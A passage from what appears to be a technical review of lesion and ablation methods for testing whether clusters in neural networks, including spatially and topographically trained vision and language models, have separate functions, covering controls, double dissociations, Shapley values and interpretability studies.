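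The loss of module B harms comparison and spares memory, which could not happen if the tasks differed only in fragility. The result for module A alone would be a single dissociation, which could be explained more simply if memory were the more fragile task and any damage harmed it first.

The random groups show how much damage to expect from lesioning any 30 units. Lesioning module A harms memory more than lesioning any of the 100 random groups. If module A were just another random group, it would have a 1 in 101 chance, or about 0.0099, of ranking worst. If the random groups had instead averaged 56% on memory and 91% on comparison, module A would look like any other 30 units, even though its own scores in the table would be the same.

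### Clusters against random groups

The most useful controls come from networks trained without a spatial penalty. In *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular*, Filan and colleagues (2020) trained feedforward networks with four hidden layers of 256 units to classify small images, pruned 90% of the weights, and then searched for clusters with a low normalised cut. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, all ten of their networks had a lower normalised cut than any of 320 versions with shuffled weights.

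For the lesions, they divided one of these networks into ten clusters. The network had been trained with dropout, which silences random units at each training step. A cluster can span several layers, so each lesion silenced only the part of a cluster in a single layer. They compared the damage with that from silencing 100 random groups of the same size in that layer. They counted a part as important if silencing it lowered performance by more than one percentage point and did more damage than silencing any of the random groups, and if the part made up at least 5% of the layer. Nine of the 24 parts met all three criteria, including these five.

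| Part silenced | Share of layer | Accuracy lost | Average loss for random groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, cluster 3 | 24.5% | 18.7 points | 0.4 points |
| Layer 1, cluster 5 | 31.9% | 10.2 points | 0.5 points |
| Layer 1, cluster 0 | 25.0% | 5.5 points | 0.3 points |
| Layer 3, cluster 2 | 52.7% | 4.3 points | −0.2 points |
| Layer 4, cluster 2 | 41.4% | 2.8 points | 0.8 points |

Size clearly does not explain the differences. Silencing a random half of layer 3 even raised accuracy slightly. But the random groups are a weak control because dropout trained the network to work without random sets of units, and hardly ever removed a whole cluster at once. The random groups also match the clusters only in size and layer, so silencing a cluster of strongly connected units would do more damage simply because of those connections.

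In networks trained this way, about 65% of an average cluster's connection weight led outside it, compared with 73% after shuffling. A cluster can therefore be important without being well separated from the rest of the network. A drop in overall accuracy also doesn't show what the cluster does, and Filan and colleagues acknowledge that their work gives "almost no understanding of the specific function" of modules.

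In *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) replaced this analysis with one that covers more networks and separates two properties, importance and coherence. Importance is the overall accuracy lost when a cluster is silenced. Coherence is the degree to which the cluster's units work on the same thing. One measure of coherence is the difference in lost accuracy between the most and least affected image classes. If a lesion lowers accuracy by 30 points on cats, the most affected class, and by 2 points on trucks, the least affected, the difference is 28 points. A cluster that served particular classes would produce a large difference.

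Each cluster was compared with 19 random groups from the same layer. The score in the table is high when unusually many clusters rank near the top of this comparison, and would average 0.98 for random groups. The typical effect ranges from 0 to 2, and is 1 if clusters have the same average effect as random groups. These results are for clusters found from the weights of the whole network.

| Network and images | Importance: score | Importance: typical effect | Class gap: score | Class gap: typical effect |
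|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, handwritten digits | 2.13 | 1.12 | 0.91 | 0.70 |
| VGG, small photographs | 1.50 | 0.68 | 2.12 | 0.41 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet photographs | 2.54 | 1.21 | 0.49 | 0.79 |
| ResNet18, ImageNet photographs | 1.42 | 0.93 | 1.13 | 0.96 |

Some clusters were much more important than expected by chance, but in two of these four networks the typical cluster mattered less than a random group. The typical class gap was below 1 in all 20 lesioned combinations of network and clustering method, which means that losing a cluster usually affected the classes more evenly than losing a random group.

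Hod and colleagues conclude that clusters perform coherent sub-tasks, though not class-specific ones. They base this on images optimised to excite a whole cluster. A single image could usually excite a cluster more strongly than a random group of units, which suggests that the cluster's units respond to related features. This is evidence of selectivity, so the lesions support the claim that some clusters matter but do not show what those clusters do.

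### Starting from the function

Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, worked in the other direction, choosing a function and searching for the weights that perform it. After training a network, they froze its weights and gave each one a probability of staying in the network, initially 0.9. They trained these probabilities so that the network performed the chosen function with as few weights as possible. The final mask either keeps a weight unchanged or removes it, because rescaling weights might create a function that the network did not have.

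Keeping only the selected weights tests whether they are sufficient for the function. Removing them and keeping all the others (inverting the mask) tests whether they are necessary. If this removal disrupts the chosen function but not another, the network needs the selected weights for the chosen function and not for the other.

In one experiment, Csordás and colleagues used a feedforward network and an LSTM (a recurrent network with gates that control what information it keeps) to add two separate pairs of numbers modulo 100, with different input and output units for each pair. The table gives accuracy on each sum. Guessing would be right 1% of the time.

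| Weights in the network | Feedforward, sum 1 | Feedforward, sum 2 | LSTM, sum 1 | LSTM, sum 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only those selected for sum 1 | 100% | 1% | 100% | 1% |
| All except those for sum 1 | 20% | 94% | 2% | 100% |
| Only those selected for sum 2 | 1% | 100% | 1% | 100% |
| All except those for sum 2 | 92% | 21% | 99% | 2% |

The LSTM shows an almost perfect double dissociation, even though it learned the same operation, addition, in both sets of weights. A double dissociation can therefore show that two parts are separate without showing that they do different kinds of work.

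When addition and multiplication used the same input and output units, the networks shared more weights in the layers next to those units and fewer in the hidden layers. Csordás and colleagues conclude that sharing depends more on where signals enter and leave than on how similar the operations are. This fits the earlier evidence that input connections can produce modules. It also means that two spatial clusters next to different inputs may dissociate simply because each processes its own signal.

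They also found weights that image classifiers needed for only one class. Removing these weights greatly reduced accuracy on that class and barely affected the others. This result need not conflict with the lack of class-specific clusters in the work of Hod and colleagues, because the two studies removed different things. A trained mask can select some of a unit's connections and leave the rest, while silencing a cluster removes whole units, including any connections that other classes use.

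Searching for a mask, like searching for a subspace, may construct a solution that the network does not use. Ramanujan and colleagues, cited by Filan and colleagues, showed that even networks with random weights contain subnetworks that classify images well. Training masks on an untrained copy of the network would show how much the search can achieve by itself. *Break It Down* (2023) uses a stricter criterion. Its network learns a rule that combines two conditions, and the mask must isolate a subnetwork that computes one condition regardless of the other. Inverting the mask then removes that subnetwork.

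### Copies that hide a function

If modules A and B both store the remembered position, silencing either one alone may change nothing, and a researcher who ran only those tests would conclude that neither is involved in memory. *End-to-end topographic networks as models of cortical map formation* gives a real example of such redundancy in a vision network, where silencing regions of similar units reduced accuracy only slightly.

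The remedy is to silence modules together, as Filan and colleagues did with pairs of important parts in different layers. Silencing cluster 0 in layer 1 reduced performance by 5.5 points and silencing cluster 2 in layer 2 reduced it by 3.5, but silencing both reduced it by 20.1, more than twice the sum. Each part also added more damage than any of 50 random groups of its size. Each part may have compensated for the loss of the other. Or the network may have had some margin for error, which one lesion used up and the other exceeded.

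With more modules, one can silence every combination and give each module its Shapley value, a measure from game theory. Imagine starting with all modules silent and restoring them one at a time. A module's contribution is the performance gained when it returns, and its Shapley value is the average of this gain over all possible orders:

φᵢ = average over orders of [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where S is the set of modules restored before module i, and v is performance above chance. If A and B both store the position and memory is worth 40 points, whichever returns first adds 40 and the other adds nothing. Each has a Shapley value of 20, although each single lesion costs nothing.

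Kayson Fakhar and Claus Hilgetag applied this method in 2022 to a small network that played an arcade game. They found that lesioning one element at a time gave biased results and missed contributions that lesioning several at once revealed. The number of combinations to test grows from 16 for four modules to more than a million for 20, so larger analyses have to sample the orders at random.

Shapley values alone do not show how modules work together. Suppose instead that A and B each store half of the information and the network needs both. Whichever module is restored first adds nothing and the other adds 40 points, so each again has a Shapley value of 20. Single lesions distinguish the two cases, because removing either module alone lowers performance by 40 points here but has no effect when the modules hold copies. Researchers should therefore report the effects of single and joint lesions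 alongside Shapley values.

### Damage that begins elsewhere

A lesion can also make a module appear to perform a function that a later module performs. If a cluster near the inputs relays the stimulus to a memory module, silencing the cluster will ruin performance on the memory task, even though the cluster doesn't store the memory.

In a recurrent network, the timing of a lesion can distinguish a relay from a memory module. If the researcher silences the relay after the stimulus has disappeared, the network should still answer correctly, because the position should already be in the memory module. Silencing the memory module at the same moment should erase the position. A lesion that lasts for the whole trial cannot distinguish the two roles.

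Joint lesions can also suggest the path that signals take. In the network that Filan and colleagues lesioned, silencing cluster 8 in layer 3 lowered accuracy by 1.3 points when the rest of the network was intact, but raised it by 0.9 points when cluster 3 in layer 1 was already silent. They infer that cluster 8 received its useful signals from cluster 3. If so, some of the 18.7 points lost by silencing cluster 3 came from depriving cluster 8 of its input. The inference is plausible but indirect, because cluster 8 may contribute little to a badly damaged network for other reasons.

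Researchers can also isolate a module by silencing the rest of the network while keeping the module's inputs. They then train a simple readout on the module's activity and test whether it can still do its supposed job. A memory module would still hold the position at the end of the delay, when a relay would have lost it. *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks* (2026) applies a similar test to a feedforward network trained on five related tasks involving bit sequences. It silences one weight at a time to find which tasks each weight affects, then tests the weights assigned to a task as a separate network. A module that fails in isolation may still contribute to the task, since it may depend on feedback from the rest of the network.

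### Silence outside the normal range

Setting a unit's activity to zero removes its signal, but other units still receive the zero as an input. Suppose a unit's activity always lies between 0.7 and 0.9, and the next unit subtracts 0.5 from it and cannot go below zero. The second unit's activity is then normally between 0.2 and 0.4. If a lesion sets the first unit to zero, the second unit's activity also drops to zero, and any other function that relies on the second unit fails. The lesion then exaggerates what the first unit does.

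This is less serious for rectified linear units, which are often at zero in normal operation, than for softplus units, which never are. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) lists the main alternatives to zeroing used in interpretability research: replacing activity with its average over a set of inputs, adding random noise, and substituting the activity from a different input.

In the example, replacing the first unit's activity with its average of 0.8 would keep the second unit at 0.3 and remove only the variation, which carries the information. Using an average over trials of one task removes information about the stimulus, while using an average over trials of all tasks also removes any signal about which task the network is doing.

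Replacing each unit's activity with its average can create a state that never occurs. If exactly one of two units is active on every trial, their activities are always (1, 0) or (0, 1), but their averages can be (0.5, 0.5). Copying both activities from another trial avoids this problem. It also gives a more specific test, because if a module stores the target's position, copying its activity should copy the position too. If the copied activity comes from a trial with the target on the left, and the network's output changes to "left", the module must affect which position the network reports, which a drop in accuracy alone would not show.

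*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) uses an intervention that keeps activity within the model's natural range. It also tests the selected units on tasks other than the one used to select them, so the way the units were selected does not guarantee the result.

### Double dissociations without modules

Béna and Goodman, who used a new readout in their own lesion measure, note that single lesions, and double dissociations based on them, can give insufficient or biased evidence about causes. Even a well-controlled double dissociation may not correspond to two modules.

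In 1995, David Plaut damaged different connections in a network that pronounced words by way of their meanings. Damage to the connections from spelling to meaning mainly harmed abstract words. Severe damage to the clean-up connections, which help the network settle on a precise meaning, mainly harmed concrete words. Concrete words had richer meanings in this network, so they benefited more from the clean-up. But the network used both sets of connections to read every word and had no separate parts for abstract and concrete words. The two sets of connections had different roles, but neither role was specific to abstract or concrete words.

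Plaut also found that lesions of equal severity in the same place had different effects. A researcher who selects striking cases can therefore find a dissociation by chance. Suppose that across 100 random lesions, the difference between the losses on two tasks follows a bell curve around zero, with a standard deviation of 5 points. The most extreme lesion in each direction will typically be about 12.5 points from zero. Presented as a pair, these two lesions look like a double dissociation, although both come from the same distribution. Reporting the results for all the lesions prevents this mistake.

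Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording showed in 2017 how misleading it can be to label a part by what fails when it is removed. They simulated an old microprocessor running three video games and removed its transistors one at a time. Some transistors were necessary for only one game. Calling one of them the *Donkey Kong* transistor would be absurd, because a transistor is a switch with no connection to a particular game. The games presumably use the chip's basic operations differently, so a broken switch can stop one game and leave the others running.

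The label was clearly wrong because engineers had designed the chip and knew how it worked. Nobody has such a design for a trained network. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024), including two of the creators of seRNNs, place causal manipulation among the tools for studying a network's physical implementation. They treat the algorithm it carries out as a separate level of analysis. A lesion may locate a part that a task needs without showing what operation that part performs.

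Reusing a module on a new task can test whether it performs a proposed operation. If module A stores positions, one could freeze it, give it new input and output connections, and train only those connections on another task that requires storing a position. They should learn the task faster than connections to a random group of frozen units would, but not if the task has no delay. The same test would show whether the two adders in the double-addition network are interchangeable.

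Networks do not seem to reuse parts this way on their own. Csordás and colleagues trained a network on a series of digit tasks that differed only in how the pixels were scrambled, so the network could have handled each task by learning only a new first layer. It still used mostly new weights in the later layers until it ran out of free ones. If a network does not reuse a module during training, that is therefore only weak evidence that the module has no function, and the researcher has to make the new connections deliberately.

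### Lesions of networks trained with a wiring cost

A literature search on 4 December 2026 found no study that lesioned the modules of an seRNN or of a recurrent network trained with BIMT. The feedforward BIMT network for modular addition has been lesioned, but it had only one task, so the lesions could not show a double dissociation.

The closest test is in *Brain-inspired wiring economics for artificial neural networks*, which used gated recurrent networks trained to recognise human activities. The Louvain method found four distinct modules in the networks trained with a wiring cost, but networks trained for task performance alone did not have these modules. The experiment silenced all the units in a module and measured accuracy on each sub-task, such as walking or falling.

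The effects varied greatly between sub-tasks. Losing module 1, 2 or 3 almost eliminated the network's ability to recognise some activities, including walking. The account of falling is inconsistent. It is listed among the sub-tasks that were harmed, but also as one that losing module 1 or 2 did not harm and sometimes improved.

This is direct evidence that modules formed under a wiring cost can matter more for some sub-tasks than for others, but it is not yet evidence that they have separate functions. The four modules average about 33 of the network's 131 units, so a lesion removes a quarter of the network on average. Only a comparison with lesions to random groups of that size could show how much of the damage is specific to the modules. Three of the modules also affected much the same activities when lesioned, which looks more like shared function than specialisation.

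When a lesion improves a classifier's score on one activity, the result needs particularly careful interpretation. A damaged network that answers "falling" to everything can no longer recognise any activity, but it will score 100% on examples of falling and 0% on the rest. These scores could wrongly suggest that the lesion spared one function and destroyed the others. Counting how often the network wrongly reports each activity would show that it is overusing one answer.

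*A connectivity-constrained computational account of topographic organization in primate high-level visual cortex* (Blauch, Behrmann and Plaut, 2022) also used a wiring cost in vision networks. Carnegie Mellon University reports that lesions in these networks had strong but not entirely specific effects.

### A test for spatial modules

The controls used for ordinary networks are not strict enough for spatial ones. A random group scattered over the grid includes a few units from every cluster, while a module is a compact patch. Silencing the patch might damage one task more than silencing the random group would, simply because neighbouring units respond alike, even if the patch has no natural boundary.

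The control groups should therefore be patches of the same size and shape that cross the boundaries between modules. In the ring with ten inputs, silencing the original arcs would produce clean dissociations, but silencing arcs shifted by five units would not, even though both divisions have the same Q. If silencing shifted patches in a trained network caused damage as selective as silencing the modules, the boundaries found by the clustering algorithm would have no special functional role.

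Alstott, Breakspear and colleagues (2009), in *Modeling the Impact of Lesions in the Human Brain*, note that the effects of a brain lesion depend sensitively, and often unpredictably, on its location. A control patch should therefore be about as far from the inputs, the outputs and the edge of the grid as the module is.

The control groups should also match the module in total connection strength, both within the group and to the rest of the network. Otherwise, removing the module may do more damage because its units are hubs. The problem is extreme in networks where most units have been pruned. In the BIMT network of Liu and colleagues, only about 100 of the 400 units were important. A random group of 24 units would include about six of them on average, so removing almost any module of 24 important units would do more damage than removing a random group. The controls should therefore come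 only from active units.

In a small network, few patches will match a module in all these respects, so testing one network is not enough to answer the question. A p-value from 100 control groups in one network also applies only to that network. Hod and colleagues trained five networks for each condition in their smaller experiments. Training many more is feasible, since Sheeran and colleagues trained 1,000 rate networks for each penalty, although they varied the penalty's strength across those networks. A lesion study should use many networks trained at each strength and treat each network, not each lesion, as one observation.

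Researchers also need to choose the tasks in advance. Four modules and 20 tasks give six pairs of modules, 190 pairs of tasks and two ways of matching one to the other, or 2,280 possible double dissociations. If chance alone produced one in every hundred, a researcher would find about 23. To avoid such false findings, the study could define the modules from the wiring, use half of the trials to predict which task each module serves, and test those predictions with lesions on the other half.

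Researchers should run the same procedure on L1 networks trained on the same tasks, using the same algorithm to find clusters. If the L1 clusters dissociated just as well, the spatial penalty would have made the functions easier to see without making them more separate.

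## Do the results hold in large vision and language models?

The spatially trained networks described so far have at most a few thousand units and learn at most 84 tasks, so each cluster could plausibly have a function of its own. A large model has many more functions than obvious clusters. An image classifier may distinguish 1,000 kinds of object, and a language model uses the same weights for grammar, facts and arithmetic. A cluster would probably contribute to many of these functions, some of which might need several clusters.

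He and colleagues list choosing a suitable unit of analysis among the technical challenges of interpreting models with hundreds of billions of parameters. A spatial cluster could serve this purpose, but only if the model's units have positions, and there is no agreed way to assign positions in a large model.

### Giving a transformer a layout

In a simple layered network, BIMT can reorder the units of each hidden layer separately. Residual connections complicate this in transformers. For each word, the model keeps a list of numbers. Every layer computes something from the list and adds the result to it, entry by entry. The fifth number in a layer's result always goes to the fifth entry, so two entries can trade places only if they do so in every layer at once. If one layer combines entries 5 and 6 and another combines entries 5 and 60, an order that shortens the wiring in the first may lengthen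 it in the second.

Attention heads, the parts of a layer that bring in information from other words, add another restriction. Swapping two whole heads doesn't change the output, but swapping units between heads generally does, because each head uses its own units to determine which words to attend to. The length of a connection between layers also depends on how one chooses to measure it. Whatever layer 3 adds to the list is directly available to layer 9, so one could count the distance as six layers or as none.

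*TopoLM* (Rathi, Mehrer and colleagues, 2024) places the 784 units of each layer's output on a 28 × 28 grid, in a different random arrangement for each layer. When every layer had the same arrangement, the model reduced its spatial loss by passing the same pattern forward from layer to layer. Separate arrangements prevent this, but they leave distance between layers undefined, so a module that spans several layers has no location.

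### BIMT with automated circuit discovery

*Evaluating Brain-Inspired Modular Training in Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nainani, 2024) tested whether BIMT helps an algorithm find circuits, small subnetworks that each perform one sub-task. The motivation was large language models, where finding circuits by hand is too slow, but the experiment used a small feedforward network that classifies handwritten digits.

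Nainani looked for one circuit that detects closed loops and another that detects straight lines. For the loop circuit, the network received an 8 in one run and a 3 in another. A 3 looks similar to an 8 but has no closed loop. The algorithm copied the activity of one unit at a time from the 8 run into the 3 run, and measured how far the outputs were from those of the 8 run. The units that brought the outputs closest formed the circuit.

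The table compares five ways of training the network. The output gap is the difference between the full network's outputs and the circuit's, so lower is better.

| Training | Loops: output gap | Loops: connections kept | Lines: output gap | Lines: connections kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 8.94 | 13.7% | 7.12 | 13.7% |
| L1 | 2.34 | 4.5% | 1.38 | 4.4% |
| L1 and swaps | 1.95 | 3.7% | 1.69 | 4.2% |
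| L1 and distance | 1.80 | 1.8% | 1.47 | 1.9% |
| BIMT (all three) | 1.27 | 1.4% | 1.33 | 1.6% |

BIMT's circuits had about a third as many connections as those from L1 alone. Most of this reduction came from the distance penalty. But the whole BIMT network was also sparser, so the smaller circuits do not show that related units had gathered into a module.

The gain in quality is less certain. For loops, BIMT's gap was clearly smaller than L1's, but for lines the two were almost equal, with widely overlapping confidence intervals. Those intervals come from resampling the test images for one trained network per method, so they do not include variation between training runs. The gap also depends on the scale of the outputs. Doubling a network's output weights would double the gap without changing its answers, and penalties tend to shrink weights. Accuracy avoids this problem. On images of 3s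 and 8s, the BIMT circuit scored 97.04% and the L1 circuit 96.08%.

BIMT cut search time by less than 2% compared with L1. Training with BIMT needed nearly 1.5 times as much memory and much more time, mainly because of the swaps. Nainani also warns that heavy pruning may cause superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has units, so that single units respond to unrelated things. A smaller circuit might then be harder to interpret. The experiment did not test transformers or check whether the units in a circuit lay in one spatial cluster.

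### When similarity between neighbours is the goal

Larger spatial models are mostly topographic networks, in which the loss rewards nearby units for being alike. In TopoLM, the spatial loss for a layer is

SL = ½(1 − corr(r, d)),

where r lists the correlation between the responses of each pair of units, and d lists the inverse of the distance between them. Suppose units A, B and C are in a row, one step apart. The inverse distances are 1 for A and B, 1 for B and C, and 0.5 for A and C. If the response correlations are 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 in the same order, they match the distances perfectly and the loss is 0. If they are 0.3, 0.9 and 0.9, the loss is 0.75. The formula doesn't include the connections between units at all.

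When neighbouring units respond alike in a network with a wiring cost, that is a finding, because the penalty does not include responses. Topographic networks are trained to have this property, so observing it mainly shows that training succeeded. Rathi and colleagues report a final spatial loss of 0.108 for their topographic network, summed over layers. If this is a plain sum over the 24 attention and feedforward layers, the correlation between response similarity and closeness averaged about 0.99 within the small neighbourhoods used in training.

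The loss does not determine what the patches respond to, how many form or how they are arranged, so these results can be informative. Margalit, Lee and colleagues (2024) give the most detailed example in *A Unifying Framework for Functional Organization in Early and Higher Ventral Visual Cortex*. They placed the units of each layer of ResNet-18, a convolutional image network, on a separate sheet. They trained the network on ImageNet photographs with a loss similar to TopoLM's and a self-supervised task that did not use category labels.

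An early layer developed a smooth map of edge orientations, with the pinwheel patterns found in the visual cortex of macaques. A later layer developed patches selective for faces, bodies, places and other categories, and the number and size of these patches did not differ significantly from those in people. The later layer also differed from the brain, for example in having patches for objects and a large central patch for places with face patches on either side.

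When Margalit and colleagues trained the network to name categories instead, the same strength of spatial loss produced no category patches, so the patches depend on the task as well as on smoothness. The spatial loss seems to affect where selective units sit more than whether they form. The network's pattern of category selectivity had a Kendall correlation of 0.69 to 0.73 with that in the human brain, compared with 0.65 to 0.68 for a network without the spatial loss. Prince, Alvarez and Konkle (2024), in *Contrastive Learning Explains the Emergence and Function of Visual Category Selectivity*, likewise report that self-supervised learning produces specialised representations without any mechanism designed for particular categories.

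But the spatial loss did not leave the representation unchanged. Margalit and colleagues measured its effective dimensionality, which is

(Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²,

where λᵢ is the variance of activity along the i-th principal direction. Four directions with equal variance give a value of 4, and a single direction with all the variance gives 1. In the later layer, the spatial loss reduced the value from 27.8 to 13.2, compared with an average of 16.7 in people. Neighbours that respond alike leave fewer independent directions, so functions that occupy separate subspaces might have less room. There was also a cost in accuracy. A linear readout classified 43.9% of images correctly, compared with 48.5% without the spatial loss.

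Margalit and colleagues estimated the length of fibre this model would need to link units that are active together in adjacent layers, and found that a stronger spatial loss reduced it. The loss may therefore act as an indirect wiring cost between layers, although it does not penalise connections for their length.

### Maps of words

TopoLM applies the same principle to a language model about the size of GPT-2-small. Rathi and colleagues trained one version with the spatial loss and one without it on 10 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of educational web text. The spatial loss raised the prediction loss from 2.966 to 3.075. This increased perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely options for the next token, by about 12%. The version with the spatial loss scored lower on a grammar benchmark (0.71 versus 0.76) but, after further training, higher on a set of language-understanding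 tasks (0.68 versus 0.65).

To measure clustering, Rathi and colleagues determined how selectively each unit responded to verbs or nouns, then calculated Moran's I, which compares each unit's value with those of its neighbours. For a row of four units with values 1, 1, −1 and −1, Moran's I is 0.33. It is −1 if the values alternate and about 0 for random arrangements of many units.

| Measurement | TopoLM | Without spatial loss |
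|---|---|---|
| Verbs against nouns, single units | 0.48 | 0.11 |
| Verbs against nouns, after simulated brain imaging | 0.81 | 0.60 |
| Concrete verbs against concrete nouns, single units | 0.80 | 0.11 |
| Abstract verbs against abstract nouns, single units | 0.23 | 0.12 |

The second row shows how measurement can make activity look clustered. Brain scans average the activity of many neighbouring neurons, and Rathi and colleagues imitated this by blurring each map. Blurring alone raised the score of the model without spatial training from 0.11 to 0.60. The human brain scored 0.96, but part of any such score comes from the scanner's resolution.

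The last two rows still concern only selectivity, but they are stronger evidence that the maps reflect something learned from language. The loss does not distinguish concrete from abstract words, yet verbs and nouns clustered clearly only when they were concrete, as in an earlier brain-imaging study.

TopoLM also developed several clusters that responded more to sentences than to strings of invented words. Most of these clusters responded similarly to one another across four kinds of text, which Rathi and colleagues count as a success because language regions in the brain do the same. For someone trying to interpret the model, the similarity is a reason to doubt that each cluster has its own function, since the clusters may hold copies of the same information.

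*Topoformer* (2025) is closer to a network with a spatial constraint on wiring, because it restricts connections within the attention layers to nearby units. It reports spatial organisation in every layer of a BERT language model without a large loss in performance. But when Rathi and colleagues tested this model with verbs and nouns, only about 11% of its units had a significant preference for either, although the map scored 0.66 on Moran's I. So a map can be smooth even when few of its units distinguish between the categories.

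### Similar weights instead of similar responses

Two other families of models compare the incoming weights of neighbouring units. *TopoNets* (Deb, Deb and Murty, 2025) arranges a layer's outputs on a sheet, with a separate map of the weights from each input. It blurs each map and rewards the network if the blurred version resembles the original.

Suppose one input has weights of 1, 1, 1, −1, −1 and −1 to six units in a row. Averaging these in blocks of three leaves them unchanged, so the cosine similarity between the original and blurred weights is 1. If the weights alternate between 1 and −1, the similarity is only 0.33. Training therefore favours neighbours with similar incoming weights, and such neighbours will usually respond alike.

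Deb and colleagues applied this to ResNet-18, ResNet-50, a vision transformer and two language models with about 125 million parameters each. When their ResNet-18 had spatial losses in the same eight places as the network of Margalit and colleagues, its performance fell by 3%, compared with 6% for the earlier network. Stronger spatial losses reduced performance further, by 25% in the most strongly organised ResNet-18. In the vision network, units selective for faces and bodies lay in similar places, while those selective for scenes lay elsewhere. The language model trained on the smaller of the two datasets had patches of units that integrate information over shorter or longer stretches of text.

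The All-Topographic Neural Network (All-TNN) of Lu, Doerig and colleagues (2023) has six layers and learned to sort images into 565 categories. Ordinary convolutional networks reuse the same weights at every position in an image, but each All-TNN unit has its own, and the loss penalises differences between neighbouring units' weights. Separate weights allow different regions to learn different features, but the network needs many more of them. IEEE Spectrum reports that it nevertheless used much less energy than other vision networks.

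### What the interventions tested

A face patch would count as a functional module if silencing it impaired face recognition but not the recognition of other categories. None of these four studies reports that test.

| Study | Intervention | Control | Selective damage to a function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margalit and colleagues | Simulated stimulation, no patch lesions | None for lesions | Not tested |
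| Lu and colleagues | Silenced half the units in selected regions of the first layer | Networks without the spatial loss | Not tested, only overall accuracy |
| Rathi and colleagues | None | None | Not tested |
| Deb and colleagues | Removed the smallest weights throughout the network | The same networks without the spatial loss | Not tested, only overall performance |

Lu and colleagues came closest to testing this. They measured how much the units' preferred edge orientations varied within each part of the first layer. Accuracy fell to 57.87% of its original value when they silenced half of the units where variety was high, but only to 90.91% when they silenced half where it was low. Convolutional networks and networks with separate weights but no spatial loss showed no such difference.

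This lesion shows that some regions matter more than others, but the two kinds of region also differ in position. Preferences varied most near the centre of the map, which receives the centre of the image, where most of the useful information probably is. Silencing the centre may therefore hide the object. Another possible explanation is redundancy, because where all units prefer the same orientation, half of them can replace the rest. Silencing the same positions in the network without the spatial loss would help to distinguish these explanations, since it would hide the same part of the image without removing a region with unusually varied preferences. Lu and colleagues suggest lesioning the face-selective units in later layers as future work.

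They also found that All-TNNs recognised a small object more accurately at positions where it produced the usual pattern of activity for its category. This connects the map to behaviour better than a resemblance to the brain does, but it is a correlation, and the same image features could produce both the usual pattern and the correct answer.

Deb and colleagues use "lesioning" to mean pruning, which sets the smallest weights in the whole network to zero. Topographic networks lost less performance than ordinary ones when pruned, but pruning does not target a particular patch, so it cannot show what any patch does.

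A direct test would be to silence a face patch in a topographic network and the same number of the most face-selective units in a network trained without the spatial loss. Silencing patches of the same size elsewhere on the map would provide further controls.

### Resemblance to the brain

Most studies of topographic networks test whether the model's map resembles the brain's. This is a reasonable goal in neuroscience, but a match does not show what a patch contributes to the model. Models can also match one map and fail to match another. *Investigating action topography in visual cortex and deep artificial neural networks* reports that networks of the kind Margalit and colleagues developed reproduce a map on the underside of the visual cortex that separates animate from inanimate objects, but not a map on its side that is organized by how people act on objects.

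The EPFL NeuroAI Lab extends the comparison to a multimodal model, Topo-Omni, which puts vision, hearing and language on one continuous sheet instead of separate maps. A speech-selective region responded less to recordings scrambled to destroy their linguistic structure but keep their acoustic energy. Its responses correlated at 0.69 with those of the corresponding brain region. Other regions matched human brain networks for language, for demanding tasks in general and for reasoning about other people's thoughts. A single sheet solves part of the layout problem because a patch can span stages of processing, but the evidence for what the regions do still comes from their responses.

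### Gains and costs for interpreters

The clearest practical gain is compression. Because neighbouring units in a TopoNet have similar weights, one can store a coarser version of the sheet. Deb and colleagues reduced the weights in the topographic layers of a language model by 80%, which cut the whole model from 125.6 million parameters to 102.3 million. The compressed models still performed well, especially those with the strongest spatial organisation. The method works only for transformers, and it reduced the performance of convolutional networks to zero. *Beyond topography* (Truong and Hasson, 2025) also reports that a local spatial loss can make convolutional networks more robust.

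Neither benefit makes a network's computation easier to explain. Compression works because neighbours are redundant, and that redundancy can keep a single lesion from revealing a function. The map would be more useful if researchers could remove an unwanted ability by silencing its patch, or change a behaviour by retraining only that patch. Both uses depend on selective effects, which these studies did not test. So far, the evidence that spatial training yields smaller circuits to interpret comes from Nainani's digit classifier.

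Penalising connections between clusters might also produce separate parts, without requiring positions. However, the results described earlier from *Sparse Competition during Training* are discouraging, because enforcing clusters reduced accuracy and did not give the modules meaningful roles.
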